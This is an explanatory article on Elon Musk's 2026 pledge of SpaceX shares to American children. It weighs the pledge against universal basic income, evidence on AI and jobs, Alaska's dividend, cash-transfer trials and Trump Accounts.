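# Elon Musk's SpaceX Share Pledge to American Children and the Debate over Universal Basic Income in the Age of AI

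## The share pledge, basic income and the fear of AI job loss

On October 19, 2026, Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, promised to give every child in the United States one of his SpaceX shares during 2027. A day earlier, the AI company Anthropic had said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit. Musk had also argued earlier in the year that the government should send everyone checks once AI puts people out of work. Commentators therefore connected his promise with universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every person with no means test or work requirement.

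Musk uses the phrase "universal high income" for a future in which AI and robots make goods so plentiful that everyone lives well. Burleigh (2026), in *Billionaire Elon Musk says he’ll give every kid in America shares*, discussed the pledge alongside his earlier remarks on the subject. In April, Musk called federal checks the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. In September, he told the state-owned China Media Group that money itself might stop mattering. Burleigh adds that Musk has not offered to pay for a universal high income himself. ABC News' *Musk pledges a share of his SpaceX company* (2026) reported the pledge along with a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

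But a share for every child is very different from a check for every adult, and much of the argument since October has confused the two.

### Basic income and its neighbors

The main schemes for paying people outside their wages differ in who gets paid, how often, in what form, and whether recipients have a legal right to the payment.

| Scheme | Who gets it | How often | Cash or assets | Right or gift |
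|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | Every person | Regularly, for life | Cash | Legal right |
| Capital grant | A person, usually when young | Once | Either | Either |
| Citizen's dividend | Every citizen | Regularly, usually yearly | Cash | Legal right |
| Social insurance | People who suffer a defined loss, such as a job | Regularly, while the loss or the entitlement lasts | Cash | Legal right |
| Musk's pledge of October 19 | Every child in the US | Once, with a hint of more | Asset | Gift |

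Under a UBI, a billionaire receives the same check as a cleaner. That makes the scheme expensive. It also means nobody has to prove they are poor or looking for work, and nobody loses the payment by taking a job.

A citizen's dividend looks much the same as a UBI to the person who receives it, but its size depends on what a shared asset or public fund earns, whereas legislators set the amount of a UBI and then fund it, usually from taxes. A fund worth $10,000 per citizen that pays out 4% a year gives each citizen $400, and less after a bad year. The fund would have to be far larger for the dividend to replace a wage.

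A capital grant is a one-off payment or asset that a person gets, usually when young, instead of a regular income. Its defenders care more about what a lump sum makes possible, such as a degree, a deposit on a house or a business, than about monthly bills. The federal government makes such a grant when it puts $1,000 into an eligible child's Trump Account, a tax-advantaged investment account that Congress created in 2025. Musk's share is also a capital grant, but from a private person.

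That exception matters because people can appeal, and if necessary sue, when a state agency wrongly denies them a legal benefit. American courts do not generally enforce a bare promise to make a gift, so a child who never receives a promised share would ordinarily have no claim. Legislators can repeal a benefit, but they have to do it in public and answer to voters.

Social insurance, by contrast, pays out when something has gone wrong. Unemployment pay replaces part of a worker's wages for a limited number of weeks after they lose a job. In the United States, claimants normally need a record of recent earnings, so a graduate who has never worked usually cannot claim. This gap is important in the debate over AI job loss.

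If an employer replaced a 45-year-old office clerk with software, unemployment pay would cover part of her lost wages for some months, and a UBI would keep arriving as before. If she had no children, she would get nothing from a plan that gave a share to every child.

### What a share gives its owner

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It entitles its holder to a matching fraction of any profit the company decides to pay out, which is called a dividend. Directors can instead keep the profit and spend it on factories, rockets or data centers, and at fast-growing companies they usually do. The shares may then rise in value, but the owner has no more cash to spend than before. To get cash without a dividend, the owner has to sell shares, and can sell each one only once.

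Musk alone holds about 4.8 billion SpaceX shares, according to Burleigh, so one share is less than one 4.8-billionth of the company. If SpaceX paid $10 billion in dividends in a year, the owner of one share would receive about $2 at most. Selling the share at the last closing price before the pledge would have raised $146.03. That price was 35.3% below the stock's peak in the days after its June market debut, ABC News reported, which puts the peak at roughly $226. Somebody who held one share from the peak to that close lost about $80 on paper.

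The argument for shares as an answer to AI is that if companies can produce more with fewer workers, income will move from wages to profits, and owners will gain what workers lose. Spreading ownership would give more households a share of those gains. This is urgent only if AI is already taking paid work away or is about to, and the evidence that it has already done so is thinner than the public debate suggests.

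### Measured effects on jobs

The most quoted figure of the autumn, 1.5 million, comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit led by Eric Holcomb and former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* describes a group, backed by two dozen companies and philanthropies, that aims to help workers train and change jobs in an AI economy.

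If white-collar employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend, the researchers calculated, the country would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Layoffs do not explain the gap. "They're not being hired in the first place," the researchers wrote of the missing workers.

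Besides AI, the researchers say higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring spree may have contributed to the decline. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and few firms had reorganized work around it, so the early part of the decline probably has another cause. The 1.5 million figure is also measured against a trend line, so it depends on how that line is drawn. A trend based on years when the workforce was growing will overshoot once that growth stops, although the 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere show that employers were still finding people to hire.

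A narrower comparison in the same report bears more directly on AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed across the broader economy. One would expect this pattern if AI were doing the routine tasks that firms used to give to beginners, but it is weak evidence of cause because industries such as software both use AI heavily and are sensitive to interest rates. The Burning Glass Institute's subtitle, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is much firmer than the caveats.

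If AI is shutting out beginners, the effect should show up among new graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026), two economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for it in individual records from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They concentrated on June, July and August 2026 because graduate unemployment is especially high in the summer and they thought 2026 might be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for an effect to be visible.

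Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates was not unusually high compared with earlier summers. They then compared the change for recent graduates with the change for older graduates and for young workers without a degree. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that hit all the groups alike, such as a slow economy. Recent graduates had not done worse than either group by a statistically significant amount. To check whether the official definition of unemployment was missing people who had given up looking, Fairlie and Wu added everyone who said they wanted a job. This raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. They also found some evidence that differences between occupations were linked to how easily people can do the work remotely. Remote jobs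 are mostly done at a computer, so this result doesn't entirely rule out an effect from AI.

Recent graduates make up a small share of the study's survey sample, so random variation could hide a modest effect. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but is serving coffee also counts as employed. Both sets of findings can therefore be right. Entry-level office jobs may be getting scarcer while entry-level workers find other jobs with lower pay or worse prospects.

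Other researchers have reached roughly the same conclusion as Fairlie and Wu. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no clear link between AI use and employment in an October 14 analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Researchers at SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, think AI could be creating pockets of disruption that national data do not show, and they see some evidence of weaker demand for young white-collar workers. They put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026 and call the job market the hardest in years for that group. They also note that human resource executives see the effects of AI mainly in merged roles and in hires that never happen.

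The national figures can be read either way. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month. A change of 6,000 is too small for the payroll survey to distinguish from zero, but the shortfall against expectations is real. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes that to people leaving the labor market. The workforce shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" and thought few idle people were left to hire. Investment in AI also helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs. None of this looks like mass unemployment, though the national totals may hide other changes.

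### Where the income goes

Wages and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half. Gross domestic income is the total that people and companies earn from production in the country. In principle it equals gross domestic product, about $33 trillion, so one percentage point is about $330 billion a year.

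Workers can receive a smaller share even as their pay rises if profits grow faster than wages, which International Business Times gives as the main explanation. Workers still had some reason to feel poorer. According to Rainey's figures, hourly wages rose 3% over the year to November, while prices rose 3.7%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a somewhat different measure, which includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their own labor, and it is also at a record low. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, in a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), said that the share held between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. The decline therefore began two decades before chatbots, and the record low alone is not evidence that AI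 caused it. AI may be prolonging the decline or speeding it up, but so far nobody has shown by how much. The case for wider ownership of companies depends on profits continuing to grow faster than wages, as they have for some time, whether or not AI is the cause.

### Forecasts

The discussion so far covers AI that firms were using by 2026, but the fear behind the talk of basic income is about future AI, and predictions about that differ widely. Musk expects machines to do most work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that economists at Goldman Sachs think the wave of layoffs has been delayed and expect one more year in which firms neither hire nor fire much.

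Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a study for the consulting firm McKinsey, think that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They also estimate that about 11 million workers in shrinking occupations may have to find a different kind of job, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how fast firms adopt the technology. Only about one in seven of those workers could move with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lower-paid 40% of jobs, chiefly office support, retail, and transportation. Many people could therefore end up worse off even if the economy adds more jobs than it loses, and most of them would have little in savings or shares to fall back on.

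The labor economist Guy Berger is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment on the scale of 2009–13 or worse, for longer. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, still expects rapid and unpleasant upheaval and falling wages in particular jobs, spread over years and probably decades. He also asks those who predict both explosive growth and mass unemployment what all the new output would be for and who would buy it. One possible answer is that the owners of the machines would buy it. Another is that the state would tax those owners and hand out the money, which is more or less Musk's idea of federal checks.

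These are judgments and models, and all rely on how earlier technologies spread. That history is a poor guide if AI comes to do nearly all paid work, and the 2026 figures, which show little disruption, do not rule out that possibility.

Some people who take the danger seriously favor responses other than payments. Irwin and Brown describe an essay in which Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, argued that full employment should come first. He would spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services, partly because workers with several offers can hold out for better pay. His proposal would at least reach the people most at risk according to the 2026 evidence, those in their early twenties looking for a first office job. Many of them have too little work history to claim unemployment pay, and they are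 a few years too old to receive a gift to children.

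## Basic income and shared ownership before the pledge: proposals and trials

Thomas Paine, a pamphleteer of the American and French revolutions, proposed a national fund in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). The fund would give every person a capital grant of £15 at the age of 21 and a basic income of £10 a year for life from the age of 50. Rich and poor would both qualify, and anyone who didn't want the money could leave it in the fund.

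Paine argued that the earth belonged to everybody before anyone farmed it. Farmers then made the land far more valuable, and Paine accepted that they owned the value they had added. But nobody could separate that value from the ground, so the farmers came to own the ground too, and everyone else lost their share of it. Paine concluded that landowners owed the community a rent, which he proposed to collect when they died. He also wanted to tax other inherited property, reasoning that nobody could grow rich alone on an island, so every fortune was partly the work of society. This second argument is the one that would apply to shares in a modern technology company, which owns little land.

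He also worked out the fund's income and costs. He took the British prime minister's estimate of England's wealth, £1.3 billion, and assumed that all of it passed to new owners once every 30 years, or about £43.3 million a year. The fund would take a tenth of the £30 million that went to direct heirs and a fifth of the £13.3 million that went to more distant relatives and strangers. This would raise nearly £5.7 million a year. Pensions for 400,000 people would cost £4 million. Grants for 90,000 young adults would cost £1.35 million, assuming one in ten of those eligible turned the money down. Paine set aside the remaining £317,000 or so for blind and disabled people under 50.

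Paine insisted he was pleading for "not charity but a right". He admired the large private charities of his day, but he thought a rich man could give away everything he had and still relieve very little of the misery around him. He also thought justice should not be left to individual choice. He promised £100 of his own money, payable once France set up the fund. He wrote that a young couple with £15 each could buy a cow and the tools to farm a few acres. Neither France nor England adopted the plan.

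### Alaska's oil dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents something close to Paine's ground rent, based on oil instead of farmland. The state puts part of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests it, and eligible residents, including children, get a check every year. The fund received its first deposit in 1977 and was worth $86.3 billion in early 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

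Alaska's annual dividend varies widely from year to year. Residents received $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, according to Juneau Empire's *This year’s official Permanent Fund dividend*. The 2024 payment was $1,702, including $298 that the state labeled energy relief, according to Juneau Empire's *This year’s Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*. In 2025 it fell to $1,000, which KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reported was the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists the 2026 payment as $1,200, including $200 for energy costs.

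Politics explains much of the variation. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed roughly $3,900 for 2025, but the legislature chose $1,000, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025). State law lets the government draw 5% of the fund's average value over five years. This draw now supplies more than 60% of the state's unrestricted general revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska Celebrates the Permanent Fund’s First 50 Years* (2026). Each dollar paid in dividends therefore leaves one less for schools, roads and other services, unless the state raises taxes or spends savings.

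The draw is roughly $4 billion a year, and a $1,000 dividend for some 600,000 people uses about $600 million of that. The fund holds about $140,000 per recipient, but if the legislature paid out the whole draw, each person would get only $6,000 to $7,000 a year and the state would lose its largest source of income.

The dividend is also a weaker right than Paine had in mind. For most of its history, a formula in state law set its size. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of its funding in 2016, and the following year Alaska's supreme court ruled that the dividend had to compete for money each year like any other program, so Alaskans are entitled only to what their legislators approve.

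Even so, many households count on the dividend. Fortune (2025) described a woman who expected her check and her two sons' checks to cover a $2,600 bill and leave the boys some spending money. Some Alaskans spend the dividend on tires or a winter vacation, while others need it for groceries, gas and internet service, which can be very expensive in the state.

### Altman's tax in company shares

A fund like Alaska's needs a valuable asset that the public already owns. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, proposed building a fund from private companies and land instead. In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) expected AI to push the price of many kinds of labor toward zero and move wealth to the owners of capital, so he wanted to tax capital and give every citizen a stake in it.

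Altman called his scheme the American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would give the fund 2.5% of their market value in shares each year, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution of cash and shares to use as they liked, but could not sell or borrow against future distributions.

Altman estimated that a decade later each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year. He started with $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double in ten years, and subtracted 15% because the tax would lower asset prices. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 per adult. Without the doubling, the same calculation gives $6,800. Altman thought that the payment could be much larger if AI sped up growth, and that it would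 buy more as goods became cheaper.

The simplest way for a company to pay would be to issue new shares, which would dilute existing owners by reducing the fraction of the company each one holds. An owner with 10% of a company who bought no more shares would have about 7.8% after ten years. Altman preferred this tax to one on profits because companies can hide profits, postpone them or move them abroad, and because citizens who own shares want the companies to do well. He acknowledged that firms might try to avoid the tax by staying private or moving overseas, and suggested rules to stop them. He also wanted a constitutional limit on the tax rate to keep voters from awarding themselves ever larger payments.

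Altman's plan and Musk's pledge would both give people shares. Altman's plan would by law charge the shareholders of every large company each year, while Musk promised shares he already owns, so other SpaceX investors would keep the same fraction of the company.

In an interview on April 30, 2026, Altman said he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as he once had and wanted "a collective alignment around shared gains", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. Earlier that month, OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay citizens directly, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026).

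### Musk's move from basic to high income

Musk first backed basic income in fairly conventional terms. In a CNBC interview in November 2016, he said there was a good chance automation would lead to a universal basic income or something like it. At a conference in Dubai in February 2017, he said some form of it would be necessary.

By November 2023, Musk was using a different phrase, "universal high income". *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs* (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023) reported that he predicted it on stage with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. His forecast was about how rich society would become, and it did not specify how a person without a job or shares would get any of that wealth.

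Musk partly answered the question of who would pay in a post on X, his social network, on the night of April 16–17, 2026. He recommended federal checks and wrote that they would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods and services by far more than the money supply, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. Within days he went further and argued that if robots raise output, "you must issue dollars to people" or there will be massive disinflation, a remark that prompted the discussion of the idea in *What Would Henry George Say?* (Dramé, 2026). So his answer is that the government would create the money. He did not name a tax or an amount per person in either statement.

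The argument relies on the economic rule of thumb that, if people spend each dollar about as often as before, prices rise by roughly the growth in the money supply minus the growth in output. Suppose the government expands the money supply by 15% in a year to pay for the checks. Prices fall by about 5% if robots raise output by 20% that year, but rise by about 11% if output grows by 4%. When output grows slowly, check recipients outbid others for the same goods, and everyone who lives on savings or a fixed wage pays for the scheme through higher prices.

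Paying some 270 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of the economy's output, and few people would call $12,000 a year a high income. American output has rarely grown by more than 5% a year in recent decades. Musk could still be right if robots make most things, but the payments would probably have to start earlier, when people first lose their jobs.

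Karl Widerquist, a philosopher and longtime advocate of basic income, agrees with Musk about the checks but not about prices. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he calls the inflation forecast possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". An October article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, *马斯克画饼全民高收入，AI干了我的活，还能给我分钱？* (2026), reports that Johns Hopkins University economist Steve Hanke doubts AI services will ever be free or nearly free, because they need so much electricity, water, chips and data center investment. Housing raises a similar problem, since robots may build houses cheaply but can't make more land in the middle of a city.

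### What Americans did with regular cash

The nonprofit research group OpenResearch ran the largest recent American test of regular payments. Altman helped to fund it, as Dramé mentions. The researchers enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois whose household income was at most three times the federal poverty line. They randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month. Participants' household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by 40%.

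*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) found that the money led people to work somewhat less. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Household income from other sources fell by around $3,200 a year relative to the control group. Recipients were paid $11,400 a year more than the control group, so their households gave up about 28 cents of other income for each extra dollar and were still roughly $8,200 a year better off.

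These estimates are larger than those many news reports quoted when the study came out. The July 2024 version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* put the drop in employment at 2.0 points and the loss of income at $1,500. The employment result depends heavily on the data source. Surveys alone give a drop of 2.3 points, the records that employers file with state unemployment insurance agencies give 6.6, and the two combined give 4.1. The employer records miss some contractors and gig workers, although Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into such work.

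The trial in Texas and Illinois found little sign that the money let people hold out for better jobs, retrain or start a business, as supporters of basic income often hope. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their periods without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months, but the jobs they found were no better, and the researchers could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but did not start significantly more businesses. Younger recipients may have spent slightly longer in education, though the difference could be due to chance. Recipients reported feeling better in the first year, but the improvement then faded.

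The payments raised recipients' living standards while they lasted. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, found that recipients spent at least $300 more a month than the control group, mainly on housing, food and cars. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. But after $36,000 in payments, recipients' net worth was about the same as the control group's, because their debts had grown by about as much as their slightly higher savings and other assets.

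Everyone in the trial knew the payments would stop after three years, which limits what we can learn from it about a permanent income. Recipients looked harder for work as the end approached, and the remaining gap in employment was no longer statistically significant after the payments ended. Bartik, Broockman and colleagues set out a plan in *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”* to follow participants' finances, work and health up to March 2026. With a lifelong payment, some people might leave work for good, while others might feel secure enough to spend years on a degree.

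A smaller trial in Compton, a low-income city in Los Angeles County, gave similar results for earnings. Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *The Design and Impact of Cash Transfers*, studied 695 households selected by lottery to receive about $500 a month for two years. After 18 months, their monthly income, excluding the payments, was $333 lower than the control group's. Total hours of work had not changed, but people who had worked less than 20 hours a week at the start were 13 percentage points less likely to be working, while single mothers worked about six hours a week more. Unlike OpenResearch's recipients, these households spent less than the control group, by $302 a month excluding cars and other large purchases, and there were some signs that they paid off debt. Only about half of the households answered the final survey, compared with 96% of participants in the OpenResearch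 trial.

Alaska's dividend can show what happens when a whole population gets the money, which neither trial could. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before 1982. They found that the dividend had not reduced overall employment, but had raised the share of people working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. They attribute this to Alaskans spending the dividend in local shops and restaurants, which then hire enough people to offset those who choose to work less. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, as Vivalt and colleagues point out, while the OpenResearch payments came to $12,000 a year.

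All of this evidence comes from places where people could find a job if they wanted one. Opponents of basic income worry most about people who stop working, but this would matter much less if AI were doing the work anyway. The harder question would then be whether the payments were large enough to live on. No American trial has tested that, because the cash in each one supplemented wages and other benefits.

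### One payment or many

A trial in rural Kenya, funded by the charity GiveDirectly, compares a single gift with a steady income. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* describes how researchers randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups. Adults in 44 villages were to get about 75 cents a day for 12 years, enough for the most basic needs. Adults in another 80 villages got the same daily amount for only two years. Those in 71 villages received about $500 at once, and those in the other 100 got nothing. After two years, all the recipients had received roughly the same amount, so any difference between them came from the timing of the payments and what they expected to get later.

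Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, reported the results at that point. In the villages with the 12-year promise, people set up more businesses and earned more from them. They did not work less overall, but they moved from wage work to self-employment. The single payment had equal or larger effects. The two-year income had noticeably smaller effects, even though it had paid people as much. According to Basic Income Today's *The first results from the world’s biggest basic income experiment*, Tavneet Suri, one of the researchers, said that small-business profits doubled in the lump-sum villages and that the effect was about half as large with two years of payments.

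Banerjee and colleagues think this is because useful investments often have a minimum size and poor people find it hard to save or borrow. Suppose a woman needs $300 to stock a new small shop. With $500, she can open it immediately. If she gets $22.50 a month and saves half, she needs 27 months, but a two-year income ends after 24. If she is promised 12 years of payments, she has time to save, or she can join a savings club whose members pay in every month and take turns collecting the whole pot. The researchers found that many people in the 12-year group did join such clubs.

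The lump sum's strong results do not show that it was the better gift, because the people promised 12 years of monthly payments did nearly as well in the first two years and had ten years of income still to come. Over 12 years, the monthly payments add up to more than $3,200, over six times the single payment. Andrew Zeitlin, a Georgetown University economist who did not take part in the study, told Michigan Public (2023) that this difference was what made the lump sum's strong showing so impressive.

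A steady income also helps when things go wrong. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients suffered somewhat less hunger, sickness and depression in 2020, but lost the extra income from businesses they had started. Those with monthly payments still to come could count on the next one whatever happened to their business. With a lump sum, "if it's gone, it's gone", as one of the researchers put it in Community Jameel's *How universal basic income would work best*.

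The Kenyan results support Musk's gift less than its lump-sum form suggests. The lump sum in Kenya worked because adults could spend it immediately on whatever would earn the most. A child can't open a shop, and if the share goes into an account locked until age 18, as Trump Accounts are, the family can't use it either. Musk has also already chosen the investment, so the gift's value depends on SpaceX alone, whereas the Kenyan recipients could invest in a business they knew and ran themselves.

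The $500 paid in rural Kenya was more than many poor people there lived on in a year, while a $146 SpaceX share is about a day's pay for an American who earns $20 an hour. The Kenyan money also reached every adult in a village at once, so new shops had customers with cash to spend. One share per child is too little to have the same effect on an American town.

Access to credit also affects which payment schedule is more useful. The Compton researchers paid half of their recipients twice a month and the other half once a quarter, with the same total. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that households paid twice a month owned cars worth about $4,300 more than those of the control group, and had better food security than households paid quarterly. In Kenya, by contrast, larger payments were more useful for buying expensive things. The researchers point out that Americans usually buy cars on credit,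 and a small regular payment fits a monthly installment. Few poor people in Kenya can get a loan, so a lump sum lets them make large purchases without one.

Researchers have also given poor American families one-off payments that were larger than the price of a SpaceX share and could be spent the day they arrived. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe two studies of a single $1,000 gift from GiveDirectly. Neither found an effect on five broad measures of economic and psychological well-being, although one found less hardship among very poor families. In another experiment, people who received $500 or $2,000 spent more for a while but were no better off on a range of financial, psychological and health measures.

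## Investment accounts for children, from early experiments to September 2026

By the time Musk made his pledge in October 2026, nearly every American child had a government-created account that could hold a share. Britain had tried something similar a generation earlier with the Child Trust Fund. The government gave a voucher, usually worth £250, to children born between September 2002 and the start of January 2011, and parents invested it in an account that stayed locked until the child turned 18. Poorer families got £500, and the government briefly made a second payment when a child turned seven. If parents did not use the voucher within a year, the tax authority opened an account for the child. A new government cut the payments in 2010 and then ended them to save money.

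The first of these children turned 18 in September 2020, and many never collected their money. In September 2024, HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, said that more than 670,000 people aged 18 to 22 had not claimed their accounts, which held £2,212 on average. Britain had about 700,000 births a year in the years they were born, so roughly a quarter of those old enough to claim had not done so. Every child had an account because they were opened automatically, but a teenager whose parents had ignored the voucher could easily not know about it. Providers of the standard account could also charge fees of up to 1.5% a year, which over 18 years takes almost a quarter of the final sum. Even when claimed, an average account held less than a month's pay for a typical full-time worker.

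### The Oklahoma experiment

SEED for Oklahoma Kids (SEED OK), an American experiment, gives better evidence of what such accounts do because it had a control group. It began in 2007 with a representative sample of the state's newborns. Researchers randomly assigned 1,358 of them to receive a college savings account and 1,346 to receive nothing. Each account opened automatically with $1,000. Clancy, Beverly and colleagues (2022) report that this deposit had grown to about $2,300 by the end of 2021, when the children were about 14, a return of roughly 6% a year over a period that included the 2008 crash. At the same rate, it would reach about $2,900 when they turned 18, or around a quarter of one year's tuition at a typical public university.

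Parents added little at first. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2011) found in *Do Child Development Accounts promote account holding, saving, and asset accumulation* that parents saved an average of $47 in the group with accounts and $13 in the control group. Nearly all of the $1,040 difference in total college savings between the groups came from the original deposit.

The accounts made the most difference to disadvantaged children, few of whom would otherwise have had college savings. But *Financial Outcomes in SEED for Oklahoma Kids*, which covers 2007 to 2014, also found that better-off children were more likely to have savings from their own families, and in larger amounts. *Financial outcomes in a Child Development Account experiment* (Clancy, Beverly and colleagues, 2021) found that the program led more parents to open their own accounts and save, including parents from less advantaged backgrounds.

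The program also made parents more committed to their children's higher education and to saving for it, according to the Brown School's *New Research*. This finding draws on a 2020 survey of parents. *A long-term experiment on Child Development Accounts* (Huang, Beverly and colleagues, 2021) analyzed that survey along with account records up to 2019. Parents' hopes are weaker evidence than college enrollment, but children born in 2007 reached college age only around 2025.

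### How a Trump Account works

Congress created Trump Accounts in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. The Internal Revenue Service set out the basic rules in its *Notice of intent to issue regulations with respect to section 530A* (2025). Each account is a kind of traditional individual retirement account (IRA), in which investments grow untaxed until the owner withdraws money. An adult needs earnings to pay into an ordinary IRA, but a child can have a Trump Account without any.

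A child with a Social Security number qualifies for an account if they will still be under 18 at the end of the year it is set up. The $1,000 federal payment goes only to US citizens born from 2025 through 2028, and someone, usually a parent, has to request it. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, so the payments would cost about $3.6 billion a year if every family applied.

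Most of the special rules apply during what the law calls the growth period, which ends on December 31 of the year before the child turns 18. A child born on October 1, 2025, turns 18 in October 2043, so the growth period ends on December 31, 2042, when the child is 17.

During those years, relatives, friends and employers can together contribute up to $5,000 a year. An employer can provide up to $2,500 of that without the employee owing tax on it. Both limits rise with the cost of living after 2027. The federal $1,000 and money from charities, states, cities or tribal governments do not count toward the $5,000, so a large gift from a charity does not reduce how much a family can contribute.

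During the growth period, the law requires the money to be invested in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 or another broad index of mainly American companies, does not borrow to invest, and charges no more than 0.1% a year. Over 18 years, a 0.1% annual fee reduces the final sum by less than 2%, while the maximum British fee would reduce it by almost a quarter.

Families cannot normally withdraw anything before the growth period ends, even in an emergency. After that, the account follows the rules for a traditional IRA. Withdrawals before age 59½ usually incur a 10% tax on top of income tax, with exceptions for expenses such as college costs and buying a first home.

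How much income tax the owner pays depends on where the money came from. Suppose a child gets the federal $1,000 and another $1,000 from her grandmother, and together they grow to $6,000. If she withdraws everything at 18, the grandmother's original $1,000 is untaxed and the other $5,000 counts as income. She also owes an extra 10% of that $5,000, or $500, if she spends the money on a car, but not if she spends it on tuition. Gifts from charities are taxed like the federal payment, so the whole value of a donated share counts as income on withdrawal, including its value when it entered the account.

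### From sign-up to automatic enrollment

At first, parents had to file a form to open an account. By the end of March 2026, they had signed up more than 4 million children, including 1 million for the $1,000 federal payment, according to the IRS's *4 million children have been signed up for Trump Accounts* (2026). About 4.5 million babies had been born since the start of 2025, so most eligible families had not yet requested the payment.

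The accounts opened for contributions on July 4, 2026, and officials marked the launch with a bell-ringing in the Oval Office two days later. On July 15, the Treasury Department (2026) reported a figure of over 6.5 million families. By July 30, the IRS had processed about 5.6 million electronic forms, and the government estimated that 73.4 million children were eligible.

Treasury originally ruled out opening accounts for everybody, partly because it could not legally share information from families' tax returns with the companies running the accounts. Under temporary regulations issued in September, it places the money in one large trust, which invests it collectively but keeps a separate account for each child. This lets the trustee buy and sell without handling anyone's tax data (Almazora, 2026, *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts*). Officials had estimated that without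 automatic enrollment, sign-ups would stall at about half of eligible families.

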